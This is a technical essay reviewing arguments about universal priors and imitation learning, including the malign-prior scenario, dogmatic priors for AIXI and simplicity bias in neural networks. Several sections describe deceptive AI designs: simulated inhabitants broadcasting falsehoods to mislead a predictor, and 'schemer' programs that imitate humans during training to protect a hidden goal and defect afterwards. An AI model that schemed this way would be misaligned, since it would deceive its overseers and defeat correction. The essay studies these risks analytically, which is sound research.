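1. A short program simulates a world with simple laws for long enough that intelligent life evolves and spreads.
2. The inhabitants discover that a short program describes their world, so a universal predictor elsewhere would give it a high starting weight.
3. They work out which parts of their world such a program would be most likely to read as its output, and take control of those parts.
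4. They look for predictors whose users make important decisions, pick one, and broadcast the data that this predictor receives.
5. At a moment that matters to them, they broadcast something false, so that the predictor's users do what they want.

The twins in Cohen and colleagues' proof predict correctly and then switch, so they need extra code to say when to switch, which makes them longer than a program that never does. An obvious objection is that the same must be true of any program that switches. Xu replies that the inhabitants need no such code, because the switch follows from what they want. The program only has to state the laws of their world, its starting conditions and how to read its output.

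Xu estimates the length of such a program using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. In one programming language the rule takes 6 bytes. Xu allows 8 more for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 to specify which cell to read and how often. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though Xu considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable. The 8 bytes for the starting pattern are a guess, since nobody has found one that leads to intelligent life.

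### The cost of locating the data

Xu's 128 bits don't cover the choice of our data from everything else the inhabitants might broadcast. Cohen and Hutter argue that this choice is as hard for the inhabitants as for a direct model, because the inhabitants also have to single out our world and the right place in it. A random choice will nearly always be wrong. Only the rare cases in which the inhabitants happen to choose our data fit the record, and specifying those cases takes additional bits.

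Christiano answers that the inhabitants have far fewer places to choose from. They can ignore the insides of stars and consider only data that someone uses to make a decision worth influencing. If there are $10^{24}$ such streams of data across all the worlds they consider, and they choose among them with equal probability, specifying ours takes about 80 bits. The direct model uses about 350 bits for the location alone.

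But Cohen and Hutter point out that a program can make the same saving without any inhabitants. Whatever distribution the inhabitants would draw from, a program could draw from it directly. Write $S$ for the number of bits needed to pick our data out of all the important streams. Apart from small constants, the three rival programs then have these lengths:

$$L_{\text{direct}}=K(\text{our world})+K(\text{location}\mid\text{our world})$$

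$$L_{\text{inhabitants}}=K(\text{their world})+K(\text{channel})+K(\text{plan})+S$$

$$L_{\text{sampler}}=K(\text{importance})+S$$

The channel term counts the bits needed to specify that the output is read from a place the inhabitants control. The plan term counts the bits needed to pick out the civilisations that decide to do all this. $K(\text{importance})$ is the length of a definition of "important and exploitable" data.

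The last two lengths both contain $S$, so it cancels when we compare them. The inhabitants have a shorter description than the sampler only if it takes fewer bits to grow beings who care about important decisions than to define an important decision in code. The sampler has no aims and never broadcasts a falsehood at a strategic moment, so an imitator that relied on it would keep acting like the human.

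### Putting numbers on the disagreement

Cohen and Christiano argued about this at length online in 2021. Cohen estimated how many bits each step would take and gave a range for where his estimate might end up after more thought.

| What the program has to pay for | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent beings emerge | 18 | 10 to 50 |
| The program's output hasn't begun by then | 18 | 10 to 30 |
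| They guess correctly how to control the output | 40 | 18 to 150 |
| They decide to broadcast data from important worlds | 15 | 8 to 35 |
| They decide to mislead the predictor later | 5 | 1 to 12 |
| Total for the inhabitants | 96 | 47 to 277 |
| Sampling from important worlds directly | 30 | 18 to 100 |

Cohen later lowered the third estimate to 25, bringing the total to 81 bits. The sampler would still have $2^{51}$ (about two quadrillion) times the weight. The ranges overlap, though Cohen said they were fairly correlated. Neither side wrote any of these programs.

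Cohen's estimate was highest for controlling the output because a program's output has no effect on the world it simulates, so the inhabitants can never observe it. For every program that writes a 1 in response to some event, an equally simple program writes a 0 in response to the same event. He concluded that the inhabitants could hardly steer the output.

Christiano replied with an example in which the inhabitants want a predictor that has seen the string $x$ to expect a 1 next. They send $x$ followed by a 1 as a series of high-energy photons, using one frequency for 1s and another for 0s. A program that reads the frequencies the wrong way round outputs $x$ with its 0s and 1s swapped. It is ruled out because this doesn't match the record, and the remaining programs of this kind all predict a 1. A wrong guess about the code therefore loses the inhabitants some weight without pushing the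 prediction towards 0. They could also send the message through many channels at once, for instance by arranging star-sized clumps of matter or building a quadrillion cameras.

That is a good answer to the claim that the inhabitants would have no control, but it doesn't settle how many bits a successful guess takes, the quantity in the third row.

The last two rows for the inhabitants add up to 20 bits, meaning that one civilisation in a million carries out the plan. Christiano found this surprisingly low, though not indefensible. He added that the inhabitants could use fewer resources by making the attempt with a probability of only 1%, which adds about 7 bits. This might hardly reduce their influence. If their programs had 1,000 times the weight of the direct model, they would control 99.9% of the prediction, and halving their weight would still leave them with 99.8%. But this reasoning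 assumes that the inhabitants start far ahead, and in Cohen's table they start far behind the sampler.

Christiano also doubted that the sampler was so short. It has to search possible worlds for important decisions, so it needs code for running other programs. He thought that even simple code of this kind would be far longer than the code for the simplest worlds with life, where the inhabitants can build their own computers once they have evolved. Cohen replied that worlds that organise themselves into simple computations should be at least as common as those that organise themselves into simple life.

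By the end, they had narrowed the dispute to two search programs. The first searches possible worlds for a decision worth influencing. The second searches for a signal that an advanced civilisation could deliberately create, such as a pattern in the highest-energy events. Christiano thought it extremely likely that the signal was easier to specify. Cohen first guessed that the programs' lengths were within 8 to 15 bits of each other, and he noted that the second would also need code to combine or choose between several signals.

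As with the twins, a 51-bit deficit means a sampled action will almost never come from the inhabitants, but an optimiser with a larger divergence budget could still follow their plan.

### Should the predictor expect to be in a simulation?

Cohen and Hutter also argue, against Christiano, that if the inhabitants were the simplest explanation of our data, we should believe that something like a demon had been feeding us our observations. Most people don't believe this, and a predictor that reasons well shouldn't favour it either.

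Wyeth (2025) once relied on the same intuition but partly gives it up in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. We know that anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it, usually a brain or a computer. A universal predictor has no such assumption built in. Its prior allows the input string to come from anywhere, including the inside of a star, so the fact that it comes from a robot's camera needs explaining. The hypothesis that somebody is simulating decision-makers explains it. Wyeth compares this reasoning to arguing that a conscious being is so much less likely than a rock that a conscious creator must have wanted it.

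In a comment that Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai describes a case where the two explanations are about equally long. A civilisation in a universe with the same laws as ours builds a trillion physical copies of our planet, each with hidden machines that can interfere. If pointing to one of the copies takes about as many bits as pointing to the original, the copies together have a trillion times the original's weight, an advantage of about 40 bits. This result depends mostly on such civilisations being common and on the pointers being equally short.

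Wyeth still doubts that the argument works in practice. The other world has to be simple, and it has to evolve intelligent life fairly early, because a late date may take many bits to state. Its inhabitants have to care about other universes, have huge computing resources to spare, and perhaps coordinate with other civilisations that have the same idea. Every important moment that passes without interference is evidence against them. Wyeth expects the predictor to learn eventually that nobody will interfere, but this could take many years.

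In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) raises a more basic difficulty. The universal mixture is incomputable, so nobody inside a program can run it or simulate anyone who does. Christiano had told Cohen in 2021 that he was thinking of people who reason about what the universal mixture would predict, and of inhabitants of programs who reason about those people, rather than of literal simulation. This avoids the contradiction but weakens the malign-prior argument, because the inhabitants have to guess the conclusions of an approximation they can't inspect.

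If the argument works, it may also apply to systems other than universal predictors. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi describes an AI system that faces a pivotal question and knows that short simulations of systems like itself take few resources to run. The system could conclude that it is probably in such a simulation and change its answer as a result, without considering program lengths.

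In a review of Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy says she thinks a learner is vulnerable if it gives more weight to simple explanations, its hypotheses are about its own stream of inputs rather than the world as a whole, and it is intelligent enough to work out which civilisations are likely to exist. An imitator that predicts a record of human actions meets the first two conditions by design.

### A part that imitates only during training

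An imitator could also end up containing an agent without simulating another universe. Cohen and Hutter discuss a version of this worry based on *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues whose own examples concern reinforcement learning. Suppose a learner adjusts a single program to make the recorded actions more probable, and the program contains a planner that has its own goal and controls the output. If the planner understands that poor predictions would lead to adjustments that might erase its goal, it has a reason to imitate the human until training ends.

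This program fits the training record exactly as well as an honest imitator, so only simplicity can favour one over the other. In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Carlsmith calls the dishonest program a schemer and sets out the case for expecting it. In a simplified analysis by Hubinger, a program's length is the combined length of its world model, planning procedure and goal, and only the goal differs between candidates. An honest program needs one particular goal, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all of them give it a reason to act like an honest program during training. Simplicity can therefore favour the schemer with the shortest goal.

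Cohen and Hutter reply that an honest imitator doesn't need a planner with a goal. Any successful schemer has to contain a part that works out what the human would do. During training, the planner only runs that part and approves its output, and in their words "a rock could do that." Any ordinary preference for simplicity should therefore favour an honest program that replaces the planner with a constant "yes". If the planner and its goal take 500 bits and the constant takes 5, a universal predictor gives the honest program $2^{495}$ times the schemer's weight.

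The saving is smaller if the two parts share code. People plan, so a model of a person may already contain a planner that the schemer can reuse. The schemer then adds only a goal and a test for whether training is over, perhaps 80 bits. But a more general argument doesn't depend on how the schemer is built. Take any schemer and fix the result of its test permanently at "training isn't over". The result is a program that always imitates. If this change takes 20 bits, then

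$$K(\text{imitator})\ \le\ K(\text{schemer})+20$$

So no single schemer can have more than about a million times the weight of the honest program, however simple its goal. Many schemers with different goals could together exceed that limit.

Cohen and Hutter don't regard their point about the constant as conclusive, because it depends on how the learner stores its programs. In a system that reuses the same components for several jobs, removing the planner might also damage the imitation for a while. They expect training to favour the imitation and gradually remove the planner.

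### Could having a goal help with prediction?

The best-fitting program could include the planner if planning improved its predictions. Cohen and Hutter trace one argument of this kind to a 2008 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Good prediction sometimes requires choosing what to think about, and those choices need an aim, in this case accurate prediction. A part of the program with that aim might find that it could predict best by first taking over the world and its computers.

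Their reply applies Occam's razor to the part's own beliefs. The part's choices have only ever affected the computation it belongs to, so a model in which their effects end with that computation fits everything it has experienced. A model in which the choices change events on Earth needs extra code to connect them to the rest of the world. The part may know a lot about Earth because it helps predict people who live there, but that knowledge isn't evidence that its own choices have effects there. A schemer must also believe that it will still exist after the next adjustment and that its later outputs will have effects outside the computer.

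How much this helps depends on the length of the extra code. For a part that already has a detailed model of the computer it runs on, the connection might take only a few dozen bits. That would be decisive against it if a rival without the connection predicted equally well, but not if the belief improved the predictions even slightly over a long record.

Commenters on Wyeth's post discuss a related possibility. A program that is itself a general learner might take 1,000 bits, far fewer than the million we assumed for a person. It would start with an enormous lead but lose some of it while learning what the person was like. If its assumptions suited people better than the outer predictor's did, it could stay ahead. One commenter worried that an inner learner with goals could wait arbitrarily long before making a false prediction, and said he might pay $400 for a post explaining why error bounds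 rule this out.

The bound on total error, which another commenter pointed to, doesn't limit the damage very much. For a person who takes a million bits to describe, it allows 50,000 occasions on which the predictor gives the person's actual action a probability of one in a million. Cohen and Hutter's argument about the constant seems more useful. An inner learner without long-term goals is shorter than the same learner with them, so the goals remain only if they help it learn or take almost no code.

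### Which notion of simplicity?

Carlsmith warns that people who make these arguments often mean different things by "simple". One meaning is the length of the program when written in a standard programming language, which is close to Kolmogorov complexity. Another is the number of parameters a trained model uses to store the program. People also sometimes call a hypothesis simple just because it has a high prior probability.

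The last usage makes it easy to confuse a class of programs with its members. Even if every individual schemer is longer than the honest program, the learner may be likely to find some schemer, because a great many goals would lead a program to scheme. In a universal mixture, 1,024 schemers that are each 10 bits longer than the honest program have the same combined weight as it does. This counting argument would hold even if no schemer had a short goal.

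The same number can also support opposite conclusions under the first two meanings. Carlsmith supposes that a model has $2^{50}$ concepts that could serve as goals. An honest model and a schemer both need to understand what their trainers want, so the schemer saves only on the pointer that marks one concept as the goal. A pointer to any concept takes at most about 50 bits. If each bit uses one parameter, that is one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion parameters, and Carlsmith thinks such a small saving may hardly matter. In a universal predictor, a program that is 50 bits shorter starts with about $10^{15}$ times as much weight.

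For imitators, the saving in program length may be even smaller. In other work that Carlsmith cites, Hubinger and co-authors suggest that "minimise the error in predicting the next word" is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. If so, an imitator that did have a goal could aim just to predict accurately, and its program would be little longer. Carlsmith also notes that a schemer needs to reason about when to cooperate and when to defect, which could lengthen its program and cancel whatever its goal saves.

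A very strong preference for simplicity would have odd consequences too. If "maximise hydrogen" were the shortest long-term goal, training should produce schemers with that goal, even if hydrogen never came up in training. Carlsmith is sceptical of this prediction. Schemers also play along with training to protect their goals, so one with a slightly longer goal would have little reason to do so if it knew that training would keep replacing its goal with a simpler one.

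## How much depends on the programming language, the prior and limits on computing?

Every count of bits so far assumed one fixed universal machine, $U$. Another universal machine, $V$, amounts to a different programming language, so the same policy can have a different length on it. The invariance theorem limits the difference. Write $K_U(V)$ for the length of the shortest program that makes $U$ behave like $V$, in effect an interpreter for $V$'s language. Put this interpreter in front of any program for $V$, and $U$ can run it. Therefore

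$$K_U(x)\ \le\ K_U(V)+K_V(x)$$

and the same argument with the machines swapped gives $K_V(x)\le K_V(U)+K_U(x)$. Neither interpreter depends on $x$.

These constants can be enormous. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* considers a string of a million coin flips, to which an ordinary machine almost certainly assigns a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. The paper then changes the machine so that the one-bit program 0 prints this string, while a 1 at the start of a program means "run the rest as before". The new machine is still universal, and it assigns the string a probability above one half.

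The same trick can reverse the ranking of any two hypotheses. Suppose that on $U$ a goal-optimal policy takes 500 bits and the human-like policy takes 8,000. Let $V$ output the human-like policy when given the program 0, and when a program starts with 1, let $V$ drop the 1 and run the rest as $U$ would. On $V$ the human-like policy takes one bit and the goal-optimal policy takes 501, so the human-like policy is now 500 bits shorter instead of 7,500 bits longer.

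In general, if $A$ is $D$ bits shorter than $B$ on $U$, then

$$K_V(B)-K_V(A)\ \ge\ D-K_U(V)-K_V(U)$$

so a reversal needs two interpreters that together take at least $D$ bits. In the example, $V$ can imitate $U$ with a single extra bit, but $U$ needs about 8,000 bits to imitate $V$, because the interpreter has to contain the human-like policy.

*Law without law* (2017) follows the usual practice of citing the invariance inequalities to justify picking any universal machine and defining everything relative to it. Sterkenburg points out that this justification depends on whether we choose the machines or the sequence first. For two fixed machines, the complexities per symbol converge as a sequence grows. But if we start with a fixed sequence, such as a record of one person's life, and then choose the machines, the two complexities can differ by any amount.

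### When data outweigh the choice of language

The table shows what happens to some earlier comparisons if we switch to a language for which the two interpreters together take 10,000 bits (an invented figure). The first column names the program that was shorter in the original language.

| Shorter program and its rival | Original lead | Evidence per action for the rival | Rival catches up, original language | Rival catches up, new language |
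|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb against the person's own policy | 7,000 bits | 1 bit | 7,000 actions | At most 17,000 actions |
| Planner with no limit on foresight against one with the person's limit | 10 bits | 0.05 bits | 200 actions | At most 200,200 actions |
| Person without the 60-bit trait against the person with it | 60 bits | 0 | Never | Never, or it leads from the start |
| Planner-reward pair against its negation | 10 bits | 0 | Never | Never, or it leads from the start |

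In the first two rows, the hypotheses predict the demonstrations differently, so a long enough record outweighs any constant difference in program length. The error bound also depends little on the programming language. If a person's policy takes a million bits to describe, a 10,000-bit interpreter raises the bound by 1%.

In the last two rows, both hypotheses give every recorded action the same probability, so more data of the same kind can't correct a bad prior. The leads in these rows are also tiny compared with the constant. If an interpreter takes thousands of bits, anyone whose argument depends on a lead of 10 or 60 bits has to specify the language and justify the choice.

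Even when the data distinguish the hypotheses, the record may be too short. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that a universal predictor makes at most $K(x)$ errors on a deterministic binary sequence $x$, but if the shortest program for $x$ is longer than the record, this bound allows an error at every step.

### Dogmatic priors

The choice of machine matters much more for AIXI, because AIXI's actions determine which of its beliefs it tests. Leike and Hutter prove that, for almost any policy, some universal prior makes AIXI follow it. They call such a prior dogmatic.

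Pick a computable policy $\pi$, such as "do nothing", and let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture over environments. Now define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts while the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent does anything else, $\nu$ stops all reward for ever. The dogmatic mixture is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. It still gives every computable environment some weight, so it counts as universal.

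While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts of the mixture predict the same observations, so their relative weights stay where they started, at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent that deviates expects nothing from $\nu$ and at most 1 from $\xi$, so

$$\text{value of deviating}\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\ <\ \varepsilon$$

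AIXI therefore follows $\pi$ if the expected reward from doing so is more than $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, AIXI would keep following $\pi$ for its whole life with an expected reward of 0.02 rather than try something that might yield 0.9.

Leike and Hutter also describe a policy that predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and earns a reward of 1 for each correct bit, so its average reward is a third. An AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior sticks to this policy, although guessing by coin toss would earn an average of a half. The trap doesn't work if AIXI cares only about the next reward, because losing later rewards then doesn't affect its choice.

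A machine that implements the dogmatic prior needs only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits to imitate the ordinary machine, or about seven bits when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. For the ordinary machine to imitate the dogmatic one, the interpreter has to contain $\pi$, $\varepsilon$ and a description of the ordinary machine. Requiring short interpreters in both directions would therefore exclude dogmas that are complicated to state, but it would not exclude "do nothing", which is a very short policy.

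Restricting the pool of environments doesn't remove the problem either. The proof above puts the mixture inside an environment, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to pools that don't contain the mixture. The adapted proof gives each environment a partner that behaves identically while the agent follows $\pi$ and punishes any departure, then shifts most of the prior weight to the partners.

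A second construction, the indifference prior, works for an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps. Every program on the modified machine starts with $m$ bits that scramble the agent's first $m$ actions. All the scrambles are equally likely, so what the agent expects to see no longer depends on what it does, and every policy is optimal. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because all its programs are longer than $m$ bits and it has to be redesigned for an agent with a longer lifetime.

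These results also undermine Hutter's measure of intelligence, which gives simpler environments more weight. Under one universal prior, a policy of doing nothing gets almost the highest possible score. Under another, AIXI scores close to zero while other policies score nearly 1. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, but say it may still serve as a gold standard.

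### Is a passive imitator exposed to the same fault?

A learner that only watches doesn't choose which of its predictions get tested. If a rigged prior favours a wrong policy that keeps predicting the recorded actions worse than a rival does, that policy loses its lead once the evidence outweighs the prior's bias. A threat of lost reward doesn't affect the imitator, because it doesn't choose actions by their value.

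A dogma about situations that haven't come up does survive the data. Like the twins in Cohen and colleagues' proof, a hypothesis can predict the same actions as an ordinary imitator until some event $E$, then predict another policy $\pi$ from then on. The data before $E$ can't separate the two, so if the hypothesis starts with half the weight, it still has half when $E$ occurs. An imitator that samples its next action will then follow $\pi$ at least half the time. In the proof, such an imitator is protected because the twins' combined weight is tiny, but a bad enough language removes that protection by giving hypotheses like them much more weight.

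If the human is still acting when $E$ occurs, their next few actions can expose the false hypothesis. An imitator already acting in the human's place gets no such correction unless it asks for help. I think this lack of correction is the closest parallel to AIXI's fault.

The usual remedy for AIXI is extra exploration. Leike and Hutter cite Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp, whose average shortfall in reward tends to zero whatever universal machine it uses. But BayesExp has to try actions that it expects to be dangerous or to lose a great deal of reward. Its shortfall can also tend to zero because it has entered a trap, where no good options remain and even a policy with very low reward is optimal. An imitator can explore with much less loss by asking the demonstrator.

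### Looking for a natural machine

Most people would say that Müller's modified machine, with its million coin flips built in, is a bad choice. Müller tried to formalise this judgement. The modified machine needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, while the ordinary one needs about a million to imitate the modified one. Perhaps, then, a natural machine is one that other machines can imitate with few extra bits.

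To make this precise, he considers a random walk among universal machines. At each step, the current machine reads one random bit. How it then responds to the rest of its input is the behaviour of some machine, possibly a different one, and the walk moves to that machine. (If only one of the two bits leads to a universal machine, the walk uses that bit.) If the walk settled into spending a fixed share of its time at each machine, those shares would weight the machines without favouring any in advance.

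It doesn't settle. Müller constructs a chain of universal machines $M_1, M_2, M_3,\dots$ in which $M_i$ reads $i$ bits, returns to an ordinary machine if they are all zeros, and otherwise turns into $M_{i+1}$. The chance of continuing along the chain for ever is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty}\left(1-2^{-i}\right)\approx 0.289$$

so a walk that enters the chain has at least a 29% chance of never coming back, and the long-run shares don't exist. He compares the chain to a computer virus that keeps producing slightly modified copies of itself.

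Some smaller sets of machines do have stable shares, but we have to choose one, and Müller proves that none is uniquely natural. If we permute the outputs of every machine in a set by the same computable rule, the new machines imitate each other exactly as the old ones did, so the new set is just as natural. He interprets the permutation as renaming the things that the strings describe. For example, a physicist who encodes the state of a gas can list either the positions or the velocities first, and the two encodings may give the same gas different complexities. He argues that any other attempt to remove the constants will run into the same ambiguity, though his proofs cover only his own approach.

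Reversing the signs in planner-reward pairs is a renaming of this kind, because the rule that swaps each pair with its negation is computable and undoes itself. For any language in which "wants to cook" is shorter than its negation, there is a mirror language in which the negation is shorter. We can't choose between the two languages by comparing how easily machines imitate each other.

### Reasonable languages for inferring values

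Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their theorem is false in some languages. One could design a language in which the program 0 produces the reasonable planner-reward pair and every other pair requires an extremely long program. They therefore restrict the theorem to languages they call $c$-reasonable.

The definition uses four operations on planner-reward pairs. Three turn a pair into one of the degenerate pairs for the same policy, and the fourth reverses both signs. Write $F_i$ for these operations and $K_L$ for length in the language $L$. The language is $c$-reasonable if

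$$\max_{(p,R),\,i}\ \big[K_L(F_i(p,R))-K_L(p,R)\big]\ \le\ c$$

None of the operations adds more than $c$ bits, so a degenerate pair is at most $c$ bits longer than the shortest compatible pair.

That makes the theorem almost a restatement of the definition, so what matters is whether $c$ is small in the languages we care about. It probably is, since the operations take only a few lines in any ordinary language, but $c$ is enormous in the language designed to favour the reasonable pair.

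Someone could still choose that language deliberately, but to build it they would already have to know the reasonable pair. The information would be in the interpreter instead of the program. A milder version might give short codes to whatever innate assumptions help people understand each other. This could work, but choosing such a language would be a normative assumption.

### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

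Sterkenburg argues that dominance, not a preference for simple hypotheses, guarantees that Solomonoff induction's predictions converge. A mixture has this property whenever it gives every hypothesis some positive weight, whether or not shorter programs get more.

He adds that the same family of universal predictors can also be described without giving program length a special role. For example, the machine's program could be generated by a bent coin that lands heads 90% of the time instead of a fair one. A program of 100 heads would then have a probability of about 2^-15, and one of ten tails about 2^-33, so the longer program would get more weight. The resulting predictor still belongs to the family and has the same kind of guarantee.

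Solomonoff, and later Rathmanner and Hutter, connected the fair coin with the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to alternatives we have no reason to distinguish. This suggests a good defence of Occam's razor, because the definition treats all sequences of program bits alike, and a preference for data with short programs follows without our assuming it. Some preference of this sort is also unavoidable, because no prior can give more than 1,000 hypotheses a weight above one in a thousand. In any language, almost all long programs must therefore have very small weights.

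A defender can also say that dominance guarantees only eventual success, and that the error bound depends on how much weight the prior initially gives the true policy. A learner whose prior favours short programs therefore learns faster when the true policy has a short program.

I find this defence persuasive as a reason to use such a prior, but less so as a justification of it. The argument from indifference treats all bits alike, but what the bits mean depends on the machine. The argument about speed assumes that the truth has a short description in our language, which is a claim about the world. Sterkenburg argues that every learner we can run makes some restrictive assumption of this kind, and that we should examine it directly.

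He has related doubts about the theory as an ideal for machine learning. Advice to approximate a universal predictor leaves open which one to approximate, and without further guidance it amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. He also cites a dilemma that the philosopher Sven Neth set out in 2023. Two computable approximations need not converge on the same predictions, even when a computable process generates the data. Defenders of the theory therefore can't use computable approximations to solve the problem of incomputability and also rely on convergence to solve the problem of choosing a language.

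For an imitator, this criticism matters mainly where several explanations fit the record of human behaviour equally well. Occam's razor then favours the shortest, and which one is shortest depends on the programming language.

### Charging for running time

Kolmogorov complexity counts a program's length but not how long it runs. The speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, also reduces a program's weight in proportion to its running time, so doubling the number of steps halves the weight. A simple version of the idea scores a program $p$ that runs for $t(p)$ steps by

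$$\ell(p)+\log_2 t(p)$$

The table applies this to three programs that predict a record of about a million ($2^{20}$) actions. The planner considers all $16^{40}=2^{160}$ sequences of 40 future actions, with 16 options at each step. The other figures are invented.

| Program | Length in bits | Steps per action | Charge for time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed simulation of the person | 1,000,000 | $2^{60}$ | 80 | 1,000,080 |
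| Table of habits | 200,000 | $2^{20}$ | 40 | 200,040 |
| Planner | 1,000 | $2^{160}$ | 180 | 1,180 |

A computer that took $2^{60}$ steps a second would need more than $10^{22}$ years to choose the planner's first action. The penalty for computing time over the whole record is still only 180 bits, so the planner keeps nearly all of its advantage in length over the table. Which program is eventually favoured depends, as before, on how well each predicts the actions. If perfect chess takes $10^{120}$ steps, the penalty is about 400 bits, which is probably still much less than the length of a program that encodes a grandmaster's judgement.

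A penalty that grows with the logarithm of running time can decide between programs that are closer in length. It might add several hundred bits to programs that simulate a whole universe until intelligent life evolves, whereas Cohen and Christiano were arguing about differences of around 50 bits. But the sampler also has to simulate worlds, so part of the penalty cancels out. The twins search for a near-optimal policy by approximating an incomputable mixture, which could take so long that even the logarithm is large. A twin with a time limit on its search would avoid most of this penalty and might still find a dangerous plan.

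Penalising programs for computation time leaves the ties over values in place. Negating both the planner and the reward adds almost no running time, and an indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy it contains. If the fastest program for a person's behaviour is a table of habits, a time penalty may even count against the reasonable planner-reward pair, which has to run a planner to get the same actions. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider complexity measures that include computation time.

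A larger penalty for computing time changes the ranking completely. Suppose the penalty is one bit per billion steps. Over the whole record, the table of habits is then penalised about 1,100 bits, the simulation about $10^{15}$ and the planner more than $10^{45}$. A planner that looks only five actions ahead considers $16^5=2^{20}$ sequences per action, so its penalty is about the same as the table's. With this penalty, the best explanation of a person who plans might combine a shallow search with a store of habits. People also have limited time to think, so penalising computing time could bring the learner's model closer to how the person decides.

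The speed prior gives a weaker guarantee than Solomonoff's prior. Under the simple version, the limit on the mixture's extra code length includes $\log_2 t$, where $t$ is the running time of the demonstrator's program and grows with the record. If that program takes a steady number of steps per action, the limit rises by one bit each time the record doubles in length. The total error may then grow without end, though the average per action still tends to zero. However, the predictor becomes computable, because programs that run for too long have too little weight to matter. By Putnam's argument, it must therefore fail on some computable sequences, including some that take longer to compute than its forecasts.

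## Do trained neural networks choose policies by simplicity in the same way?

A neural network computes its output by applying a fixed series of simple operations to its input, using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that make the recorded data more probable. This procedure does not list programs or measure their length, so the arguments about universal predictors apply to neural networks only if training happens to favour functions that short programs can compute.

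How closely a network's preference between policies must track program length depends on the argument. Training minimises the code length of the recorded actions, so a long enough record can still decide between policies that keep predicting those actions differently. But the earlier examples of ties were decided by leads of 10 to 60 bits, which mean little for a network unless its preference tracks program length that finely. The Mixtral experiment doesn't settle whether it does, because an optimiser can exploit model flaws unrelated to program length.

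### A preference measured in small networks

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied networks that take seven bits as input and return one. Such a network computes a function that gives one answer for each of the 128 possible inputs, so there are $2^{128}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$, possible functions. Mingard and colleagues drew 100 million random sets of weights for a ten-layer network and recorded which function each set produced. They estimated a function's complexity with a Lempel–Ziv measure, which looks for repeated patterns in its answers much as a zip program does.

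The probability of a function fell roughly as 2 to the power of minus its complexity, the same rate as in the universal mixture. The networks were trained on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested on the other 64. There are $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training inputs perfectly, and a learner choosing among them at random did no better than chance on the test inputs. The networks did much better than chance when the target function was simple, but badly when it was complex.

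A preference for simple functions must be strong enough to offset the greater number of complex ones. Drawing the starting weights from a distribution eight times as wide weakened the preference. The simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but the networks made far more errors on simple targets. This is because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If each extra bit divided a function's probability by 1.74, the functions of 100 bits would together be about 1,000 times as probable as the functions of 50 bits. If each extra bit halved the probability, the two groups would be about equally probable.

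Ordinary training found functions about as often as Bayes' rule predicts from the random draws, even though nobody trains a useful network by drawing weights at random. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) analyses a learner that does draw random weights until the network fits its data. If a random draw fits with probability $2^{-20}$, this takes about a million attempts on average. A simple target can be that probable, but a random draw may be so unlikely to fit a complex target that the learner never finds it.

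Mingard and colleagues saw a similar pattern in networks that classified handwritten digits and small photographs, though the networks were too large for the full Bayesian calculation. None of these tasks has a demonstrator with goals, so the results are evidence about simplicity, not about whether a network copies a person or adopts a goal.

The complexity measure also limits what we can infer. In the 32-by-32 maze, a goal and a planner took about a quarter as many bits as the table of best moves. A zip-like measure would probably find few repeated patterns in the table and rate the planner's policy as almost as complex as an arbitrary one. A network could therefore have the preference that Mingard and colleagues measured and still give the planner's policy little or no advantage.

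### The programming language of a transformer

Most language models are transformers, networks in which each position in a text can draw on information from other positions. They seem to have a built-in bias towards functions with low sensitivity, meaning that changing one input symbol rarely changes the output. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost certainly has some input for which changing any single symbol leaves the output the same.

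The function FIRST, which returns the first bit of its input, has no such input, because changing the first bit always changes the answer. Its program is a few characters long in any ordinary programming language, but the theory predicts that transformers effectively can't learn it. In the proof, such functions start with probability zero, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero. Solomonoff induction avoids this problem because it gives every computable hypothesis a positive weight.

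The earlier example of a nurse who checks for an allergy before giving a certain drug is similar to FIRST, since the right action may depend on one entry in a long record. A rule can be short to state but hard for a transformer to learn. Practical language models often do pick out single details, though, so the comparison suggests a direction of bias rather than a limit on what they can do.

*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) summarises a 2023 study as finding that transformers learn the shortest RASP program that fits the training data. RASP is a programming language whose instructions mirror a transformer's operations. If this holds generally, the choice of language is not arbitrary, because the architecture determines it. But the same literature survey reports that this simplicity bias varies with the operation each unit applies to its input, and that the scale of the starting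 weights can affect whether a transformer memorises or generalises. The effective language may therefore depend on engineering decisions that nobody made with human values in mind.

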